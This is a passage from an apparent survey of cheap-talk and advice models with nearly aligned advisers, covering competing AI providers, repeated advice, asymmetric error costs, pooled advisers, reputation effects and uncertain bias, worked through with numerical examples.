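In the model, each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will respond at every point in any conversation. The user sees all the rules, decides how to question the models, and then acts. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. They assume that such an adviser could lead the user to the best action given everything the user and the models know. The proof resembles the one for a single agent who acts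 alone:

1. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use.
2. If any provider did switch, the user would learn the best action and take it, so the result would be the same whoever switched.
3. No provider prefers that result to the equilibrium, so the weighted average of their payoffs is no higher there either.
4. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant, so the user's payoff can be at most 2ε higher there than in equilibrium.

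A second version drops the assumption about learning the best action. The user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. The same argument applies, because a provider that switched to the aligned rule would win the user whenever the equilibrium was worse than the bound allows.

Both versions depend on the providers committing themselves before they see the state, whereas an adviser in a cheap-talk game chooses its message after seeing it. As Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, a single committed adviser would be enough in the running example. Competition matters in cases like the doctor's, where even a committed adviser might gain by hiding something.

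Collina and colleagues argue that commitment describes current AI models fairly well, since training fixes a model's weights before anyone uses it. They expect cheap talk to become a better description as AI agents carry more information from one interaction to the next. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes the user draws correct conclusions from every message and the providers reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute.

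A large enough group of models will satisfy the condition if each model's payoff function is an independent noisy copy of the user's, because the errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number. With ten actions, ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, about 1,660 models are enough to guarantee an ε of 0.05 with 95 percent probability, though far fewer might do in practice. Independence is a demanding assumption for a real market, because companies that use similar data and methods may make similar mistakes, and a mistake that every model shares doesn't average out.

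In their experiments, useful mixtures needed at most 100 advisers. In one experiment, gpt-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt representing the user and under 100 rewordings of it representing misaligned advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' ratings had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser. When people's average film ratings represented the user, the reduction was about 71 percent, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual survey respondents better than any one model did.

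These tests measure average closeness, but the theorem requires the mixture to be close at every outcome that could arise in equilibrium or under perfect advice. A mixture with a small average error could still be badly wrong about the action the advisers end up promoting.

Collina and colleagues tested the theorem in small simulated markets with up to six advisers, where the user picks one. The user's payoff in the worst equilibrium was usually above the bound, sometimes equal to it, and never below it. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a large improvement.

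### Advice given again and again

A long relationship may still help a principal who has only one adviser, because it gives the adviser a reason to stay honest. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a minister and a senior official who can't get rid of each other. In their model, the principal and adviser play the advice game forever. Each round has a new, independent state, which both learn when the round ends.

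If the principal and agent are both patient enough, full honesty can be an equilibrium with no loss to the principal. The principal believes the agent until it catches a lie, and ignores everything the agent says from then on. But ignoring the agent forever hurts both of them, so after a lie they would both want to start again. The threat therefore does little to deter an agent who foresees this.

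Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for "weakly renegotiation-proof" equilibria, in which the parties never face a continuation that both would prefer to replace with another from the same equilibrium. They prove that for any given conflict, the principal's payoff in every such equilibrium falls short of its best by at least some fixed amount, however patient the parties are.

The reason is that the principal must be willing to carry out the punishment, so punishing can't leave it worse off than normal play. If normal play gives the principal nearly its best payoff, the punishment must give it nearly that much too. But the principal can get nearly its best payoff only by following honest reports almost exactly. An agent facing such a principal can gain by lying, which defeats the purpose of the punishment.

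In the running example, Kivinen and Kuzmics work out which renegotiation-proof equilibria are efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both parties. In all of them, the principal learns the state s and chooses s + λb, a compromise that gives the agent part of what it wants. Because λ is always below 1/2, the principal loses less than b²/4, which is small when the agent is nearly aligned.

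The share also has a minimum, which approaches 1/2 as the bias shrinks. With a bias of 0.01, the minimum is about 0.41, so the principal loses between 0.000017 and 0.000025. This loss is at most a quarter of the loss from delegation and less than a hundredth of the loss from one-off advice. It is again second-order in the bias.

The punishment that supports the best of these outcomes resembles a cap. After a lie, the principal keeps following the agent's reports but chooses nothing above about 0.963. The agent loses the high actions it cares about. The punishment leaves the principal no worse off than the usual compromise does, so the principal has no reason to relent.

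These results require very patient parties and a principal who eventually learns the state, which many people who rely on expert advice never do. Even then, a long relationship does not guarantee the better outcome, because repeating any equilibrium of the one-off game for ever, even babbling, is also renegotiation-proof.

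## Unequal costs of error and well-informed principals

The result that close goals lead to precise advice depends on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that payoffs are smooth around the best action, so a tiny miss upwards lowers the payoff about as much as a tiny miss downwards. The second is that the principal knows only what the agent tells it. If either assumption fails, an agent whose ideal action almost exactly matches the principal's may still communicate very little.

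### The same target but different costs of missing it

In the earlier example, the two parties had the same ideal action in every state, and each party's loss was the size of the miss, except that the agent lost only half as much from overshooting. Now let that half be any fraction κ below 1, with every state from 0 to 1 equally likely. Dilmé calls κ the relative skewness. In general, κ is the agent's loss from overshooting divided by its loss from undershooting by the same amount, all divided by the same ratio for the principal. If both parties lose twice as much from overshooting as from undershooting, κ is 1 and they have no conflict.

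The bias here is zero in every state, so full honesty is an equilibrium. If the agent reports the exact state and the principal believes it, both get their ideal action. But there are also partition equilibria, and their intervals grow in a new way:

1. If the principal learns only that the state lies in some interval, it chooses the midpoint.
2. Let a lower interval of length L and an upper one of length U meet at t. In state t, the lower message leads to an action that is L/2 too low, which costs the agent L/2. The upper message leads to an action that is U/2 too high, which costs the agent κU/2.
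3. The agent must be indifferent between the two messages in state t, so L = κU, or U = L/κ.

With a constant bias, each interval was longer than the one below it by a fixed amount, 4b. Here each is longer by a fixed factor, 1/κ. If the top interval has length T, the ones below it have lengths κT, κ²T and so on. With N messages the lengths must add up to 1, which gives

T = (1 − κ)/(1 − κᴺ).

The denominator is less than 1, so the top interval is always longer than 1 − κ, however many messages there are.

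| κ | Top interval, 2 messages | Top interval, 10 messages | Limit with more messages | Principal's average miss in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5005 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.154 | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.0013 |

When κ is 1/2, each interval is twice as long as the one below it. With four messages, the lengths are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Adding more messages mostly divides up the low states, which the agent already describes well, while a single message still covers the upper half of the range. As the number of messages grows, the average error approaches (1 − κ)/(4(1 + κ)), which is 1/12 when κ is 1/2. Without advice, the principal's average error would be 1/4.

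Dilmé points out that both parties would use a limited number of messages to divide the range into equal intervals, and would disagree only about which action to take within each. With ten messages, equal intervals would reduce the principal's average miss to 0.025. In equilibrium it is 0.083 when κ is 1/2, because the agent cannot commit to using the messages that way.

### Why full honesty does not survive

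The fully honest equilibrium requires the agent to see the state exactly. Suppose instead that it sees a reading with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. An agent that minds overshooting less than undershooting will want to aim above the reading by ε(1 − κ)/(1 + κ), which is ε/3 when κ is 1/2. The principal wants the action to equal the reading, so the noise gives the agent a small upward bias.

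As with any constant bias, the agent can no longer reveal its reading exactly. If payoffs were smooth, this would do little harm, because the intervals would shrink towards zero along with the bias. Here they don't, because away from the ends of the range, intervals shorter than 2ε grow by at least 4ε(1 − κ)/(1 + κ) from one to the next, so they soon exceed 2ε. At most two intervals can be that short when κ is 1/2, and at most ten when κ is 0.9. Once intervals are longer than 2ε, the noise no longer affects the agent's choice between neighbouring messages, and each interval is 1/κ times as long as the last. Dilmé proves that as the noise vanishes, every equilibrium approaches one of the partition equilibria above, and none approaches full honesty.

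A small bias has the same effect even if the agent sees the state perfectly. Dilmé analyzes the case of an agent whose ideal action exceeds the state by a small fixed percentage. The table uses his formula to show the length of the top interval in the equilibrium with the most messages.

| Agent's ideal action above the state by | κ = 1 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
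| 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.503 |
| 0.01% | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.500 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the parties weigh errors equally, and better alignment can make the advice arbitrarily precise. In the other columns, the advice stops improving at 1 − κ.

The direction of the bias matters. An agent that minds overshooting less than its principal does, but has a slightly lower ideal action, can give precise advice because the two differences offset each other. Dilmé shows that a constant downward bias of (1 − κ)/(2N(1 + κ)) allows N equal intervals. With κ at 1/2 and a downward bias of 1/60, ten equal intervals are possible, and the principal's average miss is 0.025. Removing this bias would leave either full honesty, which the slightest noise destroys, or a top interval longer than 1/2.

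### How much this refutes

*Communication between unbiased agents* (Dilmé 2023) studies parties with the same ideal action in every state. As the number of messages grows, their communication approaches full revelation if and only if both make the same trade-off between small upward and small downward mistakes. Continuous preferences and nearly identical ideal actions therefore do not guarantee precise advice, contrary to what economists had thought.

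The theorems of Spector and of Agastya and colleagues still hold, because they assume smooth payoffs. Near its peak, a smooth payoff is close to a symmetric parabola, even if it is lopsided further out, so the parties' different attitudes to overshooting stop mattering as the intervals get shorter. Those differences can keep mattering if a payoff has a kink at its peak, because it is then equally lopsided at every scale.

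Nearly identical payoffs do not lead to a large loss in this example either. The largest gap between the parties' payoffs is 1 − κ, which is half a unit when κ is 1/2, even though their ideal actions never differ. When κ is close to 1, the loss is about (1 − κ)/8, so it is first-order in that gap and vanishes as κ approaches 1. One interpretation Dilmé offers is that the bias is a poor measure of misalignment in such cases.

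Delegation avoids most of the problem. When κ is 1/2 and a reading is accurate to within 0.003, an agent that sets the action itself aims 0.001 too high, which raises the principal's average miss by less than 0.0002. When the agent only advises, the average miss is about 0.083 at best.

Unequal costs of error can arise from ordinary arrangements. Dilmé's two managers, who disagree about over- and underproduction, share their firm's profits equally. One estimates demand, and the other decides how much to produce and bears a private cost of effort. Suppose each unit sells for $1, materials cost 40 cents and the effort costs 5 cents. Both managers want production to equal demand. For the estimator, an unsold unit costs 20 cents and a missed sale costs 30, a ratio of 2/3. For the producer, both cost 25 cents. So κ is 2/3, and with even a tiny error in the estimates, a single message covers at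 least about a third of the possible range of demand. Dilmé advises firms to align how employees weigh different kinds of mistakes as well as what they aim for.

### Disagreement about which errors matter

When a decision has several parts, people who agree on the best action may still disagree about which part is most important to get right. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, study this disagreement when the principal has limited attention. In their example, a firm's owner must set budgets for two products. The manager knows both ideal budgets, but the owner can take in only one figure.

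Suppose the manager cares mainly about the total, and the owner cares mainly about the first product. If the owner used the manager's figure to set only the first budget, the manager would inflate that figure whenever the second product needed more money, to bring total spending closer to the ideal total. The manager has no such reason to distort a report on the total. When the two ideal budgets are independent and equally variable, the manager can credibly report either their total or their difference, but not the first budget alone. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, in general, the issues the parties can discuss depend on the agent's priorities and the distribution of states, but not on the principal's priorities.

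They give the owner weights of 98 and 2 on the two products, so a fully informed owner would gain 100. With this manager, the owner gains 50 whichever figure the manager reports. A manager who shared the owner's priorities could report either product's budget, and the owner would gain 98 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. Better alignment therefore raises the owner's gain in the best equilibrium and lowers it in the worst. Lipnowski and Ravid show that this pattern is general.

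A small difference in priorities does little harm in the best equilibrium here. If the two sets of weights are close, the three-step argument that gave the 2e bound for an agent acting alone also works when the agent chooses which figure to report. The larger risk for the owner is that the two end up discussing the wrong product, which can happen even when their priorities are identical.

### Advisers who each know a little

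The principal may also have its own information or information from other advisers. Suppose a town wants to know what share s of its residents would use a new bus route, and any share is equally likely. Each adviser has asked one randomly chosen resident and received a yes or a no. The town wants capacity equal to s, and the advisers all want s + b. Let n be the number of answers available to the town, including any it has collected itself.

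1. If all the reports are honest and l of the n answers are yes, the town's best estimate of s is (l + 1)/(n + 2).
2. Changing one answer from no to yes raises the estimate, and so the capacity, by 1/(n + 2).
3. An adviser with a no wants b more than the honest estimate. Honesty leaves the capacity b below the adviser's ideal, while a lie puts it 1/(n + 2) − b above.
4. The adviser therefore tells the truth if b is at most 1/(n + 2) − b, which means

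b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

An adviser whose true answer is yes has no reason to lie, because lying would lower the capacity. The condition is the same whatever the other answers are, so the adviser doesn't need to know them.

| Answers pooled (n) | Effect of one report | Largest bias for honesty | Town's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/60 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/600 |

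A lone adviser with a bias of 0.05 is honest because a lie would move the capacity far beyond what the adviser wants. When 98 answers count, a lie moves the capacity by only 0.01, so the same adviser would lie at every opportunity. Allowing only two answers kept a lone adviser honest, as coarse steps did in earlier examples, but pooling many answers makes the steps small again.

With n answers, the average squared error is 1/(6(n + 2)). If every adviser has bias b, at most 1/(2b) − 2 answers can be honest. With that many, the error is b/3, about the same as with a single adviser who has the same bias but knows the state exactly. If the advisers had no bias, the town could make its error as small as it liked by asking more people. With a bias of 0.05, asking a thousand advisers is no better than asking eight, at least in equilibria where each adviser either tells the truth or says nothing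 useful. The extra advisers do no harm if the town ignores them and everyone knows which eight it listens to.

### Polls and networks

Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, found this limit for a policymaker who polls citizens with different ideologies. Full honesty is an equilibrium only in small polls. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008), in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, explain that large polls can still be informative if the policymaker is a moderate, with enough citizens on either side. Citizens close to the policymaker's views answer truthfully, and the rest give whichever answer suits their ideology. As the poll grows, the truthful share shrinks towards zero, but the number of truthful answers grows without limit, so the policymaker eventually learns the state, which a policymaker whose views are far from everyone else's cannot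 do.

In the bus example, the share of honest advisers falls quickly as the poll grows. Suppose the advisers' biases are evenly spread from −0.5 to 0.5 and the town knows each adviser's bias. If m advisers are honest, their biases are at most 1/(2(m + 2)) in either direction, and they make up 1/(m + 2) of all advisers. In a poll of 10,000, m is 99, so about 1 percent are honest, with biases below 0.005. A poll a hundred times larger would have only about ten times as many honest respondents. Real pollsters usually don't know who the moderates are, and Morgan and Stocken show that ordinary polling statistics are then biased and misstate the margin of error.

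In *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013), everyone gives advice and makes decisions. When messages are private, one person can be honest with another only if their biases differ by at most 1/(2(k + 3)), where k is the number of people who send that listener truthful messages. This is the same as the town's condition, with n equal to k + 1 because the listener also has a signal of their own.

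An adviser can be honest despite much larger conflicts when its message is public. Suppose it must send the same message to two listeners, one who wants an action 1 lower than the adviser does and one who wants it 1 higher. A lie that moves one listener's action in the adviser's favour moves the other's against it, so the adviser tells the truth. If the messages were private, honesty with both listeners would require each conflict to be no more than 1/8. Galeotti and colleagues also find that extra information can help. If the second listener instead wants an action 1.4 higher, the adviser can't be honest when each listener has only its own signal and the adviser's message. But if someone else also informs the second listener, that listener reacts less to the adviser, so the two temptations to lie come closer to balancing and honesty becomes possible.

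### A principal with its own reading

Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, returns to an agent who knows the state exactly and gives the principal a noisy reading of it. This reading pulls the principal's action towards the truth whatever the agent says, so the agent risks less by exaggerating. But the agent can't predict the reading, and the principal relies on it more when the message is vaguer, so an agent that dislikes risk has some reason to be precise. Moreno de Barreda shows that for any bias, a sufficiently accurate reading ends communication entirely.

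With a bias of 0.05 and no reading, the best equilibrium has three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If the reading has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries fall to about 0.09 and 0.39, which makes the intervals less even and the message less informative. When the standard deviation is below about 0.09, the agent conveys nothing.

When the bias b is small, the principal can still decide accurately after communication stops, because it stops only once the error in the principal's own reading has a standard deviation of about 1.8b or less. A principal relying only on such a reading has an average squared error of at most about 3.3b², much smaller than the b/3 it would lose with good advice and no reading. With a bias of 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.008 with the reading alone and about 0.016 with advice alone.

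The principal can still end up worse off overall. In another of Moreno de Barreda's examples, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the bias is 1/3. If the principal has no reading of the state, the agent reveals whether it is 0, and the principal's average squared error is 0.042. A reading that is right 70 percent of the time makes the agent in state 0 willing to exaggerate, so nothing the agent says is credible and the principal's error rises to 0.071. To avoid this loss, the principal would have to go without a reading, because it always wants to use one after hearing the message. However, the conflict in this example is not slight, since the bias is a third of the range.

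A nearly uninformative reading does little damage in this model, where the partition equilibria converge to those of Crawford and Sobel as the reading becomes uninformative. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, find cases in which even an infinitesimal amount of private information held by the principal rules out the agent's best equilibrium. Their agent ranks the principal's actions the same way in every state, as a lobbyist might. The equilibria that fail require the agent to be exactly indifferent between two messages in both possible states, and any private information can break that indifference. These cases involve serious conflict, so they are weak evidence about nearly aligned agents.

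### When there are only two options

In the bus example, the agent could be honest if its bias was small enough. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009) gives an example in which any bias, however small, prevents honesty. In that example, the principal has only two possible actions, and its own information is as reliable as the agent's.

Suppose a patient decides whether to have an operation after hearing a surgeon's advice. The operation is equally likely to be right or wrong for the patient. The patient and the surgeon each privately see the result of a test that is correct 90 percent of the time, and the two tests' errors are independent. Both get a payoff of 1 if the decision is right. The surgeon also gets a small bonus b if the operation goes ahead, and the patient gets the same bonus if it does not. Here b measures how strongly each party prefers one option,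 not the distance between their ideal actions.

Suppose the surgeon's test is against operating, and the patient would believe an honest report. If the patient's test is also against it, the patient will refuse whatever the surgeon says. If the patient's test favours it, an honest report leaves the evidence exactly balanced, and the patient refuses because of the bonus. A lie would make both tests seem to favour operating, and the patient would agree. So the lie changes the decision only when the two tests conflict, and then operating is as likely to be right as wrong. The surgeon gains b and gives up nothing, so any positive b makes lying worthwhile. Ishida and Shimizu show that no partly informative equilibrium exists either.

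This result depends on the patient having only two options. Suppose the patient were instead choosing a dose anywhere from 0 to 1, with squared-error losses and the same two tests, and the surgeon wanted a dose b higher than the patient did. A lie would then move the dose by about 0.49 whether or not the tests agreed, so the surgeon would be honest for any b up to about 0.24. Lying about a dose risks pushing it past the level the surgeon wants, whereas in a yes-or-no decision the patient's own test keeps the lie from having any effect in the cases where it would do the most harm.

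The result also requires the two tests to be equally accurate. If the patient's test is only 80 percent accurate, then when the tests conflict, the surgeon's is right 69 percent of the time. The surgeon then has something to lose by lying, and is honest for any b below about 0.38. If the patient's test is 88 percent accurate, this limit falls to about 0.10, and it reaches zero when the tests are equally accurate.

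But the patient loses very little when communication fails at a small b. Two equally accurate tests lead to the right decision no more often than one does, since the patient can only guess when they conflict. The surgeon's information would only let the patient refuse more often in doubtful cases, which is worth 0.09b. More generally, whenever a bonus of b stops communication in this example, the patient loses less than b/2 compared with knowing both results.

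The loss can be substantial within that limit when b is large. With a bonus of 0.5, a patient whose own test is 76 percent accurate learns nothing from the surgeon and decides correctly 76 percent of the time. Without that test, the patient could rely on an honest surgeon and be right 90 percent of the time.

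## Rare conflict and uncertainty about the agent's bias

In most of the examples so far, the agent's goals differ slightly from the principal's in every state, and both parties know by how much. But an agent may instead agree with the principal completely in nearly every state and oppose it in the rest. A principal may also face an agent that is almost certainly aligned, or one whose bias is known to be small but is otherwise unknown. In some of these cases the loss shrinks quickly as conflict becomes rarer, but in others even a tiny chance of conflict can make a perfectly aligned agent useless.

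### Candidates an employer would rather not hire

The "toxic" types in Eliaz and Frug's model are candidates whom an employer would rather not hire. Suppose candidates' abilities θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the employer hires a candidate of ability θ for a task of difficulty a, both get θ − (a − θ)². If the employer doesn't hire, it gets 0.05 and the candidate gets less than any job would give. Candidates with abilities below 0.05 are toxic because they are worth less than 0.05 to the employer even when the task's difficulty matches their ability.

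Without toxic candidates, everyone could state their ability exactly, as any agent with zero bias can. Their presence limits what all the others can say:

1. No message can come only from toxic candidates, because the employer would turn them away and they would do better to send another message. The lowest message must also come from enough good candidates to make hiring worthwhile.
2. If candidates with abilities from 0 to y send that message, the employer assigns a task of y/2 and expects a payoff of y/2 − y²/12. This reaches 0.05 when y is about 0.102.
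3. A candidate of ability y gets a task that is y/2 too easy. If candidates just above y could state their ability exactly, this one would copy them and get an almost ideal task. To remove the temptation, the next message must lead to a task that is y/2 too hard, so it must also cover an interval of length y.
4. The same argument applies at the top of that interval, and so on up the scale. All the intervals have the same length, which is at least 0.102, so at most nine fit between 0 and 1.

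A candidate of ability 0.9 therefore can't describe that ability precisely, even though the employer who hears the message knows that the two of them agree on the best task.

At the team-optimal outcome, the employer turns away the toxic candidates and gives everyone else their ideal task. In the best equilibrium, the employer hires everyone. If r is the value of not hiring, which is also the share of toxic candidates, hiring the toxic candidates lowers the average payoff by r²/2, and using N equal intervals lowers it by another 1/(12N²).

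| Share of toxic candidates | Shortest possible interval | Most messages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.207 | 4 | 0.0102 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 | 9 | 0.0023 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 49 | 0.00008 |

The loss is second-order in the share of toxic candidates, partly because toxic candidates become less harmful as they become rarer. Hiring one reduces the employer's payoff by at most r.

Delegation helps here too. An employer who hired everyone and let them choose their own tasks would lose 0.00125 when r is 0.05, about half as much as with the best advice. But the employer would have to promise not to dismiss workers who chose the easiest tasks.

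Eliaz and Frug prove that only finitely many messages are possible under a wide range of payoffs and distributions of ability. Their proof covers equilibria in which each message covers an interval, and assumes that both parties mind tasks that are too hard as much as tasks that are too easy. Without that symmetry, the effect of the toxic types can disappear at higher abilities. In one of their examples, the employer minds a task that is too easy four times as much as one that is too hard, and so assigns a task two thirds of the way up each interval. Each interval is then half as long as the one below it. If not hiring is worth about 0.116, the lowest interval can run from 0 to 0.25 and the next from 0.25 to 0.375, and everyone above 0.5 can state their ability exactly.

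In another example, mismatches become more harmful among the ablest candidates. The employer hires everyone who claims to be in the bottom three quarters but rejects some who claim to be in the top quarter, even though all of them are worth hiring. A candidate on the boundary would get a more suitable task by claiming to be in the top quarter, so that claim must carry some risk of rejection. However, almost a fifth of the candidates in this example are toxic.

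### When the employer can check

An employer might hope to solve the problem by watching how people perform. Eliaz and Frug add a second period, and the employer gets a reading of the worker's ability before it starts. The reading is exactly right with a probability of at least one half, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The employer can then keep the worker in the same task, change the task or dismiss the worker.

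The readings give the least able workers a new reason to lie. If a worker of ability 0 sends the lowest message, a reading of 0 fits the message, and the employer may dismiss the worker. If the same worker claims to be in the second interval, a reading of 0 contradicts the claim, so the employer attributes it to chance and ignores it. The second message can deter this lie only by leading to a very unsuitable task, which Eliaz and Frug calculate would have to be above 0.5. But with three or more intervals, the second task could not be above 0.5, because the lowest interval is the shortest and all the others are equally long.

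So any equilibrium where the employer sometimes dismisses someone has at most two intervals, however rare toxic candidates are. With two intervals, the average squared error in the first period is at least 1/48, or about 0.021. If a tenth of candidates are toxic, the employer's total payoff over the two periods is 0.990 without readings and less than 0.984 with them.

The condition about dismissals matters when toxic types are very rare. Suppose they make up 1 percent of candidates and half of all readings are random. If the employer knows that a worker is in the bottom sixth and gets a reading of 0, keeping the worker is worth about 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.01 from dismissal. The employer therefore never dismisses anyone, and six equal intervals are possible, compared with 49 without readings. The number possible with readings grows as toxic types become rarer.

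### A good mechanic with no customers

When one agent serves many principals in turn, a small chance that the agent is bad can do much more damage. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a model in which the agent's desire to look good leads to "the loss of all surplus". Wolitzky (2024) explains the mechanism in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*.

A mechanic faces a series of customers, each of whom comes only once. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the current customer and also cares about future customers. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which were needed.

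Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is bad. If there were only one customer, a good mechanic would be honest, the customer would expect a payoff of 0.985, and the loss would be only 0.015. With a long series of customers, the arrangement unravels:

1. A bad mechanic replaces every engine and an honest one replaces half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, the chance is about 56 percent, and after eight it is about 72 percent. Customers stay away once it exceeds two thirds, so eight in a row would end the business.
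2. Now suppose the mechanic is good, has replaced seven engines in a row, and finds that the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it earns 1 and drives away all future customers. Doing a tune-up instead costs 2 but proves that the mechanic isn't bad, which brings in 1 from every later customer. A mechanic who values a payoff next period at more than three quarters of the same payoff today will do the tune-up.
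3. The customer who comes after seven replacements can therefore expect a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever the car needs. Either way the repair is right half the time, for an average payoff of −0.5, so the customer stays away.
4. Seven replacements in a row now end the business, so a good mechanic will do anything to avoid the seventh. The customer who comes after six replacements foresees this and stays away too. The argument continues back to the first customer, who never comes.

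Each customer's loss is therefore 1 instead of 0.015. Making bad mechanics rarer doesn't help, because it only lengthens the chain. If one mechanic in a million were bad, it would take 21 replacements in a row to drive customers away, but the business would unravel from there in the same way.

The full proof also covers mechanics and customers who randomise. It starts from the highest level of suspicion at which anyone would still hire the mechanic. Just below that level, another engine replacement would end the business, so a good mechanic would avoid replacing engines. No customer would then come, so the highest level cannot be above zero.

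This version of the theorem assumes that customers always hire a mechanic whom they know to be good. Without that assumption, the mechanic can get some work in equilibrium, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. In many other models, patience makes agents more trustworthy.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the features that produce this result. Customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, later customers learn nothing. Everything the mechanic could do to attract customers must risk looking bad, as honest engine replacements do. There must not be too many mechanics who are always honest, whatever the effect on their reputation.

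Changing any of these features can solve the mechanic's problem. For example, a good mechanic might give the first customer a large enough sum of money along with the repair. A bad mechanic wouldn't do this, so the gift removes all suspicion, and the good mechanic can then work honestly. The problem also disappears if customers can see exactly what the mechanic would do in each case, but not if they get only imperfect information about how past repairs turned out.

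With these payoffs, if the chance that a mechanic is unconditionally honest is above one third, customers can come regardless of how they expect other mechanics to behave, and a patient good mechanic can do almost as well as possible. But when unconditionally honest and bad mechanics are both rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives. A company with a fleet of cars gains from keeping a good mechanic in business, whereas a one-time customer would bear the whole risk of a visit and most of the benefit would go to others.

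### Advisers who avoid looking biased

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) finds a similar distortion when one adviser serves the same principal twice. One of his examples is an investor whose financial adviser may secretly be trying to sell off surplus stock.

Suppose the investor chooses an amount between 0 and 1 to put into an asset that is equally likely to turn out good or bad. The ideal amount is 1 if the asset is good and 0 if it is bad, and the investor's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen amount and the ideal. The adviser sees a private signal that is right 75 percent of the time, then says "buy" or "don't buy". A good adviser has the same payoffs as the investor, while a biased one always wants the investor to put in more. The investor sees how the asset does, updates their opinion of the adviser, and then asks the adviser about a second asset.

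1. In the second round, nobody has a reputation to protect. A good adviser is honest, and a biased one always says "buy". After "don't buy", the investor puts in 0.25. After "buy", the amount depends on trust: 0.75 if the investor is certain that the adviser is good, 0.70 if 90 percent sure, and 0.58 if 50 percent sure. A good adviser therefore wants the investor's trust, purely so that good advice will count.
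2. Suppose that a good adviser is also honest in the first round, that a biased one always says "buy", and that the investor starts out 90 percent sure that the adviser is good. If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, trust falls to 87 percent. If it does badly, trust falls to 69 percent. If the adviser says "don't buy", trust rises to 100 percent, whatever happens to the asset.
3. So even a correct "buy" damages the adviser's reputation, and a good adviser with a favourable signal has a reason to say "don't buy".
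4. If good advisers do this, "don't buy" conveys less and the investor reacts less to it. That makes the lie less costly for the current investment, and so more tempting.

Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first-round advice conveys nothing at all, even when the adviser is good.

In this two-round model, however, a small chance of bias has a weak effect. When the biased adviser cares equally about both rounds and the chance of bias is 10 percent, Morris's formulas imply that a good adviser can still be honest unless the second decision matters about 84 times as much as the first. If the chance of bias is 1 percent, that figure rises to about 4,200. The investor loses little by slightly distrusting a good adviser, so a good adviser loses little by letting trust fall slightly. The mechanic's customers, by contrast, leave when trust falls too far, so the mechanic's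 next job can decide the future of the business.

A longer relationship doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In one of Morris's examples, no informative equilibrium exists even though there are infinitely many rounds and the good adviser is extremely patient.

The result also depends on several features of the advice:

- The adviser's information must be imperfect and impossible to verify. If the signal were always right, the investor could treat any mistake as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about the future would tell the truth.
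- The investor must know the direction of the possible bias. If an adviser might equally well be biased towards buying or against it, honesty is an equilibrium in the two-message version.
- The good adviser must care only about results. One who dislikes lying for its own sake is more likely to stay honest.
- The investor can't promise in advance to reward accurate advice or to follow a fixed rule.

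If the adviser made the investment directly, a good adviser could also prove good faith by investing so little that no biased adviser would do the same. The good adviser would forgo some profit on the first asset but keep their influence over the second.

The investor may still gain overall from judging the adviser, because biased advisers sometimes hold back to keep their influence and the investor learns whom to trust. *Good Lies* (2019) adds that some lying can help the principal choose better advisers later, if the lies come mainly from biased experts and not from good ones trying to look unbiased.

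### When the size of a small bias is uncertain

The bad mechanic and the biased financial adviser both have goals far from the principal's. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, instead consider a bias that everyone knows is small. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, but the state and the action can be any number. It is common knowledge that the bias is between −ε and ε, but its exact value and each party's beliefs about it are not common knowledge.

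If it were common knowledge that the bias was zero, the agent could report the state truthfully. Miura and Yamashita study equilibria in which the agent does so whenever both parties take a zero bias for granted. They prove that for any positive ε, however small, there is a set of possible beliefs under which, in every such equilibrium, any action may follow any state.

The proof relies on a spiral of exaggeration and discounting like the one a known bias causes. Let ε be 0.01. A principal who assumes the agent has no bias believes every report, so an agent with a bias of 0.01 who expects this principal adds 0.01 to its report. A principal who expects that agent subtracts 0.01, an agent who expects that principal adds 0.02, and so on.

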